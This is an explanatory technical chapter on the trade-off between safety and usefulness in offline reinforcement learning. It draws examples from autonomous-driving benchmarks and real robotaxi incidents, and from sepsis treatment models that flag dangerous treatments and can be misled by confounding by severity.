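The designer should count a delay as a cost only when it is likely to injure someone, and should then take that injury out of the return to avoid counting it twice. If every lost minute counted, the cost would become the return with its sign reversed, and a cautious trip on an icy road could break the limit merely by taking longer. Information about these injuries often has to come from outside the driving log, because the log ends when the passenger gets out and the harm from arriving late may only show up days afterwards.

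## Driving: when caution stops the car from being useful

A driving log may never record the harm done by a late arrival, but a simulator can at least measure how much progress a car loses by driving cautiously. In the nine MetaDrive tasks, most of the return comes from moving forward along the road.

Gong and colleagues compared several methods on these tasks. Here, their own method, TraC, imitates the best quarter of the safe trips and avoids the unsafe ones.

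| Method | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of all data | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| Clone of safe data | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| TraC | 0.53 | 0.55 |

CPQ learns a value for each action and penalises unsafe actions as if they were missing from the data. BEAR-Lag adds an adjustable safety penalty to a method that keeps the policy near the recordings. Both count as safe because their cost is below 1, but they made almost no progress. CPQ's reward was slightly below 0, which is the reward of the worst recorded trip.

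A parked car would normally have a cost of zero, but both policies had costs above zero. The benchmark averages results over cost limits of 10, 20 and 40, so one unit of cost per trip gives $(0.1+0.05+0.025)/3$, or about 0.06. CPQ's cars therefore had about one violation per trip, and BEAR-Lag's had nearly seven. CPQ's cars may have left the road soon after starting, which in MetaDrive adds a cost of 1 and ends the trip, so a policy that fails this way can still pass the safety test.

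TraC met the limit on all nine tasks. The policy cloned from the safe trips had a cost of 3.25 on the hard road with sparse traffic, but averaged 0.24 on the other eight tasks.

### How much of the caution was necessary?

On the medium roads, a car could drive safely with very little loss of progress. According to figures from Seo and colleagues, who used the same recordings, the best tenth of the safe trips had returns of at least 97% of the highest return of any trip, safe or not. Yet Gong and colleagues' clone of the safe trips had a reward of only 0.24 to 0.33. It was slow because it copied the average safe trip. TraC, which copied the better safe trips, reached 0.74 to 0.80.

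On the hard roads, by contrast, a safe trip needed only about 58% to 64% of the highest recorded return to be among the best tenth. The returns alone don't show whether safety requires slower driving on those roads or the safe drivers in the data were slower than they had to be.

Seo and colleagues compared their method, DexDICE, with DemoDICE-S on these tasks. DexDICE copies high-return drivers but tries to stay within what safe drivers also did, while DemoDICE-S tries to match both groups.

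| Method | Return | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of high-return trips | 0.76 | 1.68 | 1 of 9 |
| DemoDICE-S | 0.33 | 0.28 | 9 of 9 |
| TraC, with estimated labels | 0.23 | 0.04 | 9 of 9 |
| DexDICE | 0.50 | 0.69 | 7 of 9 |

DexDICE's 0.50 and TraC's 0.53 in the first table are not directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues gave TraC the true reward and cost of every trip, while DexDICE had neither. The cost limits also differ. Seo and colleagues used a limit of 40 on the easy roads and 20 on the others, so an easy trip with a raw cost of 30 scores 0.75 and passes. Under the three-limit average, the same trip scores 1.75 and fails.

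Seo and colleagues also ran TraC with the true rewards and costs. Over the nine tasks, its average return was 0.34 and its average cost was 0.04, compared with a return of 0.53 and a cost of 0.55 in Gong and colleagues' own tests. The same method gave such different results on the same recordings that small differences between the two tables are not meaningful.

In the second table, whether DemoDICE-S or DexDICE is the better choice depends on the road. On the easy road with sparse traffic, DemoDICE-S had a return of 0.01, compared with 0.23 for DexDICE. On a real street, a return of 0.01 would mean a car that hardly moves even in light traffic. On the seven tasks where DexDICE kept within the limit, its return averaged 0.46, compared with 0.33 for DemoDICE-S.

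DexDICE exceeded the limit on the other two tasks. On the hard road with average traffic, its return was only 0.04 higher than DemoDICE-S's and its cost was nearly four times as high, so a designer should clearly prefer the slower DemoDICE-S policy. The choice is harder on the medium road with sparse traffic, where DexDICE's return was 0.79 and DemoDICE-S's was 0.24. A different threshold for what counts as permitted would have kept DexDICE within the limit on both roads with little or no loss of return, but finding that threshold on a real road would mean counting crashes.

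### The freezing robot

Well before these experiments, in 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in work on robots moving through crowds. A robot that predicts each pedestrian's path separately becomes less certain the further ahead it predicts. In a dense crowd, the pedestrians' possible positions soon cover all the free space, so the robot judges every route dangerous and stops.

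Suppose ten pedestrians each have a 10% chance of stepping into the robot's path. If their movements are independent, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A robot that accepts a risk of at most 20% will never set off, although people cross such crowds all the time.

Pedestrians can walk through a crowd because they make room for one another. Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate predictions of each person would not be enough for a robot to do the same, because it also has to account for how people respond to it. A car trying to merge has the same difficulty. If it assumes other drivers won't respond to it, it may wait for a gap that only opens once it starts to move.

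### Adding mistakes to imitation

Learned driving policies can also freeze because they copy good driving without learning the reasons for it. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy on about 60 days of expert driving, or roughly 30 million examples. When a parked car partly blocked a narrow street, a policy that only imitated the experts would get stuck behind it or hit it, even when there was room to pass.

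The expert data contained no collisions, so Bansal and colleagues simulated some by altering recorded paths. They shifted a path's midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road.

Extra losses measured how far the car's predicted position overlapped with other vehicles or areas off the road, so the policy did not simply learn to make these paths unlikely. These losses stop affecting training once the overlap reaches zero. The altered paths also showed the car returning to its lane, so the policy could learn what to do instead of crashing. The altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones to keep the policy from learning to swerve.

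The researchers also switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, leaving the safety losses to guide the policy on those examples. The resulting policy collided in 10% of 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, while every other version collided in about half. However, in two of 20 encounters with a slow vehicle, it tried to go round and grazed the edge of the road. Some of the other versions stopped behind the slow vehicle and stayed there.

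Bansal and colleagues also removed recordings in which the car stood still for long periods, rather than training the policy to imitate or avoid them. These recordings were safe but achieved nothing, like the parked car in the four-trip example.

Their tests showed that prediction accuracy is a poor measure of how well a policy drives. The purely cloned policy predicted the experts' recorded paths more accurately than the final policy did, but drove far worse once its own actions determined what happened next.

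Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used a different division of labour. They combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco with reinforcement learning in simulation, where the policy could experience the results of its own mistakes. Its objective was

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr] .$$

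The reward $r_t$ covered only safety. One term was $\min(d-1,0)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. This term was −0.6 for a car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 0 for a car more than a metre away. A second term penalised getting too close to the edge of the road.

This reward includes nothing for moving, so a car parked in an empty space gets the best possible score. The incentive to drive has to come from the imitation term. Lu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning alone may produce a car that is technically safe but struggles to make progress in traffic.

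On the most difficult scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or road departures) than imitation alone. The tests also measured how far the car travelled along the route compared with the human driver. Each test lasted ten seconds and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the tests could show the car making less progress than the human driver, but not a queue forming behind it.

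### Recent training on collisions and near misses

Later work has made the negative examples more precise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, looked for dangerous paths that closely resemble good ones. They searched a library of 16,000 four-second paths for those that ran on average 0.3 to 1 metre from the expert's path and that a safety evaluator scored zero. About 86% of the training scenes had at least one such path.

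Their method, NegWAM, continues to imitate the expert and adds a loss for coming too close to a bad path:

$$\ell=\max(0,\ 0.9a-d) ,$$

where $a$ is the distance between the bad path and the expert's, and $d$ is the distance between the bad path and the one that the policy predicts. If the bad path is 0.8 metres from the expert's, the policy has to stay at least 0.72 metres from it. A prediction 0.5 metres away has a loss of 0.22. The expert's own path has a loss of zero, so avoidance never conflicts with imitation, and the policy gains nothing by moving further away than necessary.

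NegWAM's gains were modest, but they did not make ordinary driving worse. On a set of difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built on real recordings, it scored 40.4 out of 100, a relative gain of 4.1% over the best comparable method. On ordinary scenes it scored 93.3, against 92.9 for the strongest competitor. In HUGSIM, a simulator it was not trained on, it scored 30.6, and a similar model without the negative examples scored 27.2.

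A small number of well-chosen dangerous scenes can have a larger effect. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that in the large majority of their collisions, driving systems detected the threat but failed to respond. Generating 50 dangerous scenes for each system, each paired with a safe escape, roughly halved the collision rate of two systems and largely preserved their normal driving.

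The scenes worked best for the system whose weaknesses they targeted. When one system trained on scenes designed for the other, it improved only about a third as much. This fits the earlier calculation in bits, where a policy learned little from a bad example unless it was likely to make the same mistake. The escape also helps because it shows the car what to do instead.

Training for safety can still make a car more hesitant. *SAFER* (2026) reports the results of one round of retraining a system that predicts the consequences of its actions before choosing one.

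| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Vehicle collisions per 100 km | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Episodes in which the car got stuck | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Share of the route completed | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third, but the car got stuck two-thirds more often. The overall driving score rose by only 0.03, too little to distinguish from chance. Almost anyone would accept more delays in return for fewer collisions, but if getting stuck sometimes means stopping across a tram line, the table omits part of the danger.

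Some of the added braking was clearly right. In one recorded state, the driver kept accelerating towards a vehicle ahead and hit it 1.6 seconds later, whereas the *SAFER* planner braked. The planner braked harder than the recorded driver in 98.5% of 200 collisions of this kind.

### How benchmarks score a car that stands still

Whether such a change counts as an improvement depends on how a benchmark combines progress with safety. The first version of NAVSIM used this score:

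$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12} .$$

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve. TTC measures whether the car leaves enough time to avoid a collision, and C measures comfort. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

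A car that drives well but causes a crash with another vehicle scores 0. A car that stands still where it could have moved, but does everything else right, scores $7/12$, or 0.58. The scoring therefore puts safety before progress but is lenient on cars that freeze. It also excludes some collisions in which the car was stationary, which it counts as not the car's fault. If a car stops without reason in a fast lane and another driver runs into it, the benchmark may record no violation.

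*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reduced catastrophic failures, meaning scores of zero, by 48% compared with an earlier system. It used safety constraints during training and further guidance while the system plans its path. This is a substantial gain in safety, but a car that stood still instead of crashing would also avoid a zero, so the count alone doesn't show how the car avoided failure.

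The same feature affects NegWAM's choice of bad examples, which all score zero under the second version of the NAVSIM metric. That version adds checks such as obeying traffic lights, but slow driving alone still doesn't produce a zero, so slow, safe paths aren't among the bad examples.

The public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each violation. One collision with a pedestrian halves the factor, so a car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 0.5, the same as a car that stops halfway and hurts nobody. Few people would consider those trips equally good, so a designer should look at collisions separately rather than rely on the combined score.

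Benchmarks also differ in whether other traffic reacts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes NAVSIM as a non-reactive simulation, and Bench2Drive (which runs in CARLA) and HUGSIM as closed-loop, so the car faces the consequences of its own driving. Only a test with reactive traffic can show whether a hesitant car causes dangerous overtaking or a blocked junction.

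### When driverless cars stopped on real streets

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. It explained that the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm they could proceed, and that the power cut had caused a surge in these requests.

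Waiting for confirmation at a broken traffic signal is safe but unhelpful when one car does it, and can be dangerous when many cars do it at once during an emergency, because they can block fire engines and ambulances. Waymo responded by changing its software so that its cars would account for regional power cuts and proceed more decisively.

An accident in the same city in October 2023 shows that a car can also cause harm while trying to reach a safe place to stop. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually the right response to a collision because it clears the road, but here the only safe action was to stay still.

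Making cars bolder carries the opposite risk. Waymo said in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive because very passive driving did not work well on busy streets. That year, US regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The school district in Austin reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and the company issued a software recall in December. No public evidence establishes that the push for assertiveness caused these errors, but waiting longer was plainly the safe choice in front of those buses.

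### Which driving to avoid, copy or use as a limit

A designer should train the car to avoid actions that endanger people in the given situation, such as crossing on red or passing a school bus with its stop sign out. The label should cover only the few decisive seconds of the trip. Each example should also come with a safe alternative, as in *ChauffeurNet* and the 50 generated scenes.

Stopping on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance endangers people just as a reckless manoeuvre does, so the cost function has to include such stops. MetaDrive's default cost function omits them.

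The car should copy safe driving that also makes good progress, such as passing a parked car with enough room or returning to the centre of the lane after drifting. On roads like MetaDrive's medium ones, the best safe trips are nearly as productive as any, so the car has little to gain from copying dangerous drivers. Where no safe driver did well, it can copy more from high-return drivers, but only actions that safe drivers also took.

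Recordings of ordinary slow trips are best used only to show which actions are permitted, so that the car learns the correct actions without copying the speed. The designer can leave out long periods of standing still, as Bansal and colleagues did, but should keep those where the car had a reason to wait. Otherwise the car may learn to stop at a red light but not to remain stopped while the light is red.

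The San Francisco power cut is harder to fit into this scheme, because no single trip contained a dangerous action. An operator labelling each recording separately would have marked most of the cars' stops as safe. To catch the problem, the operator would also need a limit on how many of its cars may block junctions at the same time.

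## Healthcare: ruling out treatments without withholding care

Withholding treatment from a patient with sepsis may kill them, whereas a car can usually stop without harming anyone. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors often treat it with fluids through a drip and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and both carry risks. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients end up with too much fluid, which can make their breathing fail, and that death rates are higher at high doses of vasopressors. A learner has to avoid dangerous treatments without undertreating patients.

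Hospital records are better suited to ruling treatments out than to finding the best one. A learner can tell that a treatment often ends badly from enough similar patients who received it, but finding the best treatment requires knowing how every alternative would have turned out, including those that doctors rarely tried. If 80 out of 100 similar patients died after receiving a treatment, doctors have reason to worry about it even if nobody knows what would have saved those patients.

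*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduces dead-end discovery, a method based on this difference.

### Dead-ends and rescue states

In a medical dead-end, the patient dies whatever the doctors do next. In a rescue state, some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery, but the patient can still die if the doctors choose badly. Many patients are in neither state, such as one who has a 20% chance of dying even with the best care.

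The method learns two value functions. The first uses a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the second uses a reward of +1 when a patient recovers. Neither function discounts later rewards, so a death counts the same no matter when it happens.

Suppose a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ and then has a probability $p$ of dying under some plan for later care. The expected reward in the first function is $-1\times p+0\times(1-p)=-p$. The optimal value, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, is the highest that any plan can achieve, so it belongs to the plan with the smallest $p$:

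$$-Q_D^*(s,a)=\min_{\text{later care}}\ \Pr(\text{death}\mid s,a) .$$

This is a minimum because real doctors may not choose the best treatment at every later step. Likewise, $1+Q_D^*$ is the highest chance of survival possible after the treatment. With perfect estimates, $Q_D^*$ would be enough on its own. Fatemi and colleagues use the second function, $Q_R$, to confirm its results.

The minimum risk has three parts:

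$$-Q_D^*(s,a)=F_D(s,a)+P_D(s,a)+M_D(s,a) ,$$

where $F_D$ is the chance of dying at once, $P_D$ is the chance of entering a dead-end, and $M_D$ is the chance of avoiding both but dying later despite the best care. Suppose a treatment kills 10% of patients at once and sends 20% into a dead-end. The other 70% reach a state where the best care still loses 30% of them, which adds 0.21. The minimum risk is therefore 0.51.

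### A cap on each treatment

Fatemi and colleagues want a policy to avoid a treatment in proportion to its danger. If the treatment leads to death or a dead-end at the next step with a probability of at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose it with a probability of at most $1-\lambda$. For example, a policy may choose a treatment that does so 80% of the time at most 20% of the time. They prove that a policy meets this condition if it obeys a cap on every treatment:

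$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a) .$$

Since $M_D$ can't be negative, $-Q_D^*$ is at least $F_D+P_D$, so the cap is at least as strict as the condition. In the example above, the condition allows a probability of up to 0.70 and the cap allows up to 0.49.

However, there may be no policy that obeys the caps. Suppose a patient has five possible treatments, each with a 90% risk of death. Each cap is 0.1, so the caps add up to 0.5, but the probabilities in a policy must add up to 1. The theorem shows that a policy within the caps is secure, but not that one exists. With $n$ treatments, one exists only if their risks add up to no more than $n-1$. Doing nothing doesn't solve this, because it is one of the options and has its own risk and cap.

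The same thing can happen when one treatment is clearly the best. If four treatments each carry a 90% risk and the fifth carries a 50% risk, the caps add up to 0.9. Any doctor would give the fifth treatment, but its cap limits it to at most half of the patients.

The caps can even require a worse treatment. Suppose two options carry a 40% and a 60% risk of death. Their caps are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to exactly 1, so the only policy that obeys them gives the worse option to 40% of patients. Under that policy 48% of patients die, compared with 40% if everyone received the better option. This happens because the caps are based on how each treatment compares with certain survival, rather than with the patient's other options.

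Fatemi and colleagues avoided these problems in their experiments by using the two value functions to warn doctors, rather than using the caps to choose treatments.

They also argue that dead-ends are much easier to learn than the best treatments. Whatever follows a dead-end is either another dead-end or death, so a learner can identify one without estimating the value of any other course of treatment. Their argument covers problems small enough to store a separate value for every state and treatment, with all the values starting at −1. But a value of −1 means certain death, so the learner would also rule out any treatment that is missing from the hospital's records.

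### What the sepsis records showed

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Of these, 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and grouped treatments into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. One neural network condensed each patient's history of 44 measurements into a state, and two others estimated the value functions. They tested the result on 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors held out from training.

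A treatment raised a red flag if its $Q_D$ was at most −0.25 and its $Q_R$ was at most 0.75. The $Q_D$ threshold corresponds to an estimated minimum risk of 25%, far below the certainty that defines a dead-end. The patient's condition raised a red flag if the median $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ across all 25 treatments met the same thresholds.

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments flagged: non-survivors | Treatments flagged: survivors | Conditions flagged: non-survivors | Conditions flagged: survivors |
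|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Twenty-four hours before death, more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors raised a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If both rates held for the whole test group, the flags would mark about 34 patients who died and 16 who lived. About a third of the warnings would therefore be false alarms, because survivors are far more common. The flags also missed most deaths, since even four hours before death, about 80% of non-survivors were receiving a treatment that raised no red flag.

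The paper's introduction describes the flagged treatments as reducing patients' chances of survival, but the table doesn't establish this. At 24 hours, non-survivors' conditions were flagged almost as often as their treatments, and from 12 hours onwards their conditions were flagged more often. If the typical treatment for a patient also crosses the threshold, the flag mostly reflects how ill the patient is and gives little information about the doctor's choice.

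Fatemi and colleagues also aligned the records of 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors by the time of their first flag. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that treatment may have helped to push patients into dead-ends, and that better options were available. But the same pattern would appear if the patients were getting worse and the doctors were responding. The researchers answer that both groups had similar values and organ-failure scores up to that point. That makes large differences between the groups less likely, but it can't rule out differences that the scores don't measure.

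The records also mix deaths that nobody could prevent with deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment. A patient's record could end in "death" because staff had disconnected life support or because the patient had asked for treatment to stop. In one case the paper describes, the family asked for comfort care only, and the patient died shortly afterwards.

Suppose doctors usually stop treatment when patients reach a certain condition. Nearly all of those patients will die, and a learner will classify the condition as a dead-end even if further treatment could have saved some of them. If doctors then stop treatment because of that classification, later records will appear to confirm it.

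Fatemi and colleagues did not validate the method on data from another hospital, ask clinicians to assess its advice, or check whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. They warn that the networks were probably extrapolating beyond the data. They say nobody should use the flags alone to refuse treatment, or take even a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

### When the sickest patients get the strongest treatment

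The main danger in learning from these records is what statisticians call confounding by severity. Doctors give the strongest treatment to the patients who are most likely to die, so a learner can wrongly attribute deaths from the illness to the treatment.

In this invented example, 800 patients are moderately ill and 200 are severely ill. Strong treatment helps both groups. For simplicity, suppose nothing else affects both the doctors' choice of treatment and survival within each group.

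| Patients | Light treatment | Strong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 35 of 700 die (5%) | 4 of 100 die (4%) |
| Severely ill | 12 of 20 die (60%) | 72 of 180 die (40%) |
| Everyone | 47 of 720 die (6.5%) | 76 of 280 die (27.1%) |

A learner that can't see how ill the patients are has only the last row of the table to learn from. Strong treatment looks four times as deadly as light treatment, and its 27.1% death rate exceeds the 25% threshold for a red flag. The learner predicts that 65 patients will die if all 1,000 receive light treatment, about half of the 123 who died under the doctors' care. In fact, 160 would die, 40 of them moderately ill and 120 severely ill. Withholding strong treatment would therefore cause 37 more deaths than the doctors' care, although the learner predicts 58 fewer.

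If the state includes severity, the learner can infer that strong treatment is better for both groups. But a fixed threshold still raises a red flag on both treatments for severely ill patients, and a doctor who takes the flags as advice might reduce the dose.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this bias in 21,189 intensive-care stays from the same Boston database. They sorted patients' conditions into 200 states and treatments into 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They explain that if a state mixes sicker and healthier patients, the learner will recommend too little treatment for everyone in it, because the healthier patients received less treatment and survived more often.

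They reduced the problem by giving more weight to measurements that correlated with treatment, septic shock (the most severe form of sepsis) and survival when they formed the states. They also included each patient's treatment over the previous 12 hours. After these changes, patients with and without shock who shared a state had received more similar doses of vasopressor. Even then, the estimated value of a policy that never gave vasopressors and always gave the least fluid was not significantly different from that of the doctors' care.

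This result more likely arose because the states still left out some of what the doctors knew than because withholding both treatments from everyone is about as good as what doctors do. Liu and colleagues point out that their estimate treats doctors as if they picked treatments at random, in the recorded proportions, for all patients in the same state. If the doctors could tell which of those patients needed more treatment, their real results would be better than the estimate.

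How researchers prepare the records can also make a treatment look harmful. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. When doctors increased the insulin in response to high blood glucose, they typically did so about 14 minutes after the reading. Researchers often average records over intervals of up to four hours, which puts the reading and the insulin increase into the same interval.

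A common procedure matches each dose with the readings from the previous interval, to keep later readings from influencing an earlier decision. The high reading that prompted the dose then appears to come after it, as if the insulin had raised the glucose. This reversal affected over 70% of the pairs. The study covers insulin, not vasopressors, but both sepsis studies above also used four-hour steps.

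### Warning earlier by looking at the worst cases

Dead-end discovery bases its warnings on average outcomes. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the average of the worst cases instead. Their method, DistDeD, estimates the full distribution of outcomes for each treatment and averages the worst share $\alpha$ of it. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and it replaces $Q_D$ in the cap:

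$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a) .$$

Each outcome is either −1 or 0, so for a treatment with a risk of death $p$, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes is $-\min(1,\,p/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a 5% risk counts as 50%, and any treatment with a risk of 10% or more has a cap of zero. Five treatments with a 10% risk each would all be ruled out, although the original caps would allow each of them up to 90% of the time. This would be unusable as a rule for choosing treatments in intensive care. Killian and colleagues use the estimates only to give warnings, and users can adjust $\alpha$ and the thresholds.

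They tested DistDeD on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. On average, DistDeD gave warnings 10 hours earlier than the original method. It also separated survivors from non-survivors better, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.66. This measure is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen non-survivor as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

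Two changes produced this gain, and either one alone achieved most of it. Looking at the worst cases raised the score to 0.77, and so did giving the original method a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data.

DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier than the original method did, by a similar number of hours, so some of its earlier warning comes from flagging patients more readily in general. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments, so confounding by severity remains a problem.

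### Judging a policy without trying it on patients

A hospital can't safely test a new treatment policy by trying it on patients, so researchers estimate its results from existing records. One common method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model on the records to predict the total reward the policy would earn.

Frost and colleagues checked these predictions in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of some animal studies. They trained three algorithms on the simulated records of virtual patients, then used the policies to treat new virtual patients. When the training records kept their natural timing, the predictions were fairly accurate. When the researchers averaged the records over two or four hours, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. With four-hour averages, every policy did worse than the one that produced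 the data. The evaluation did not detect this because it relied on the same distorted records as the training.

Records also contain almost nothing about treatments that doctors rarely give. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark, turns the MIMIC-III records into a simulation with 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only about 13% of the pairs of state and treatment occur often enough in the records to estimate what follows, so the rest rely on assumptions. The default assumption is that a rare treatment has the average effect of the common ones in the same state, but users can instead assume that it is always fatal.

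*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much depends on this assumption. The table gives the share of patients who survive under each assumption.

| Policy | Rare treatments work like the average | Rare treatments always kill |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 78% | 1% |
| The doctors' recorded behaviour | 78% | 42% |
| A learned policy, free to use rare treatments | 80% | 71% |
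| The same method, limited to common treatments | 80% | 80% |

Alif and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The lower end always holds, since nothing is worse than death. The upper end holds if rare treatments work no better than the common ones they replace. One policy is reliably better than another if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. With the assumption about rare treatments, the researchers could reliably tell which policy was better in 46.3% of the comparisons where at least one policy used such treatments, compared with only 6.6% without it.

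This is a practical argument for conservative learning. A policy that sticks to common treatments has a single estimated value in the benchmark, as the last row shows, because the estimate doesn't depend on the assumption. The estimate can still be wrong if the records are misleading. The restriction resembles the one in DexDICE, and *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies it to the care of children on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs.

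The benchmark doesn't measure the harm this caution could do. Its rare treatments may be fatal or average, but they are never better than the best common treatment. Limiting a policy to common treatments therefore does no harm in the benchmark, even if it would rule out a rarely used drug that saves lives in a real hospital.

Researchers can also put the limit on the patient's condition instead of the choice of treatment. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) describes treatment policies that must keep lactate under control in simulated sepsis patients. High lactate is a sign that too little blood is reaching the tissues. The constrained policies were at least as effective as the unconstrained ones and earned more reward. This kind of limit doesn't favour withholding treatment, because an untreated patient's condition can violate it too. The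 policies' results, however, depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces sepsis.

Researchers can test an offline policy in a simulator by letting it act. In *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learners train on fixed data and then treat simulated patients. CQL, a conservative method, got its best organ-failure scores with policies fitted to individual patients, but its policies for groups of similar patients did worse than a single policy for everyone.

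### Tests on real patients

Very few learned treatment policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026, and 45 relied entirely on past records. Two used simulators, and only three included a prospective trial, in which researchers try the policy and follow what happens. Those three trials covered type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, but not sepsis.

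Evidence can look promising without such a trial, as it did for VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. Its developers published results in October 2026 from 4,296 adults. At one hospital, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice spent 5.0 more days alive and off the ventilator, and at another the difference was 3.1 days. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned these patients to care that followed the advice. Doctors may depart from standard settings when a patient is doing badly, so agreement with VentPilot could partly reflect easier cases. The developers weighted the comparison to make the groups more alike, but weighting can't correct for differences that the records leave out.

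Recent sepsis research is a warning about such associations. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on patient records to find a rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug doctors add when the first vasopressor isn't enough. The rule recommended starting it earlier and in more patients than doctors did, and patients whose care matched the rule were less likely to die.

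In November 2026, a randomised trial found that starting vasopressin earlier did not lower mortality or improve other outcomes, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026). This makes the benefit suggested by the records look much less certain. It doesn't refute the learned rule, because the trial compared earlier with later use and did not test whether a rule can pick the right moment for each patient.

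There is more experience with systems that only warn doctors. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed sepsis patients in five hospitals that used TREWS, an early-warning system that flags possible sepsis but does not judge treatments. Patients were less likely to die if staff confirmed the alert within three hours, but the study did not randomise who got a quick response.

### Flagging a treatment or choosing one

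A system that chooses treatments has to pick something for every patient, even when every option looks bad or the records contain hardly anything, whereas a system that flags treatments to avoid can flag nothing when it has no useful evidence. Flagging also leaves the decision to a doctor, who can see things that the records miss and may realise that a treatment only looks deadly because it was given to the sickest patients.

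Liu and colleagues designed their system to advise doctors by ruling out doses. For each four-hour step, it shows three ranges of doses: those it accepts, those it rejects and those that never occurred in the data for similar patients. It rejects a dose if, with 99% confidence, the dose's estimated value is lower than that of the best one. Showing the unobserved doses separately is valuable because it distinguishes doses nobody has tried from doses that went badly. But the confidence level only accounts for random variation. If the records make strong treatment look deadly, more such records will only increase the statistical confidence in that error.

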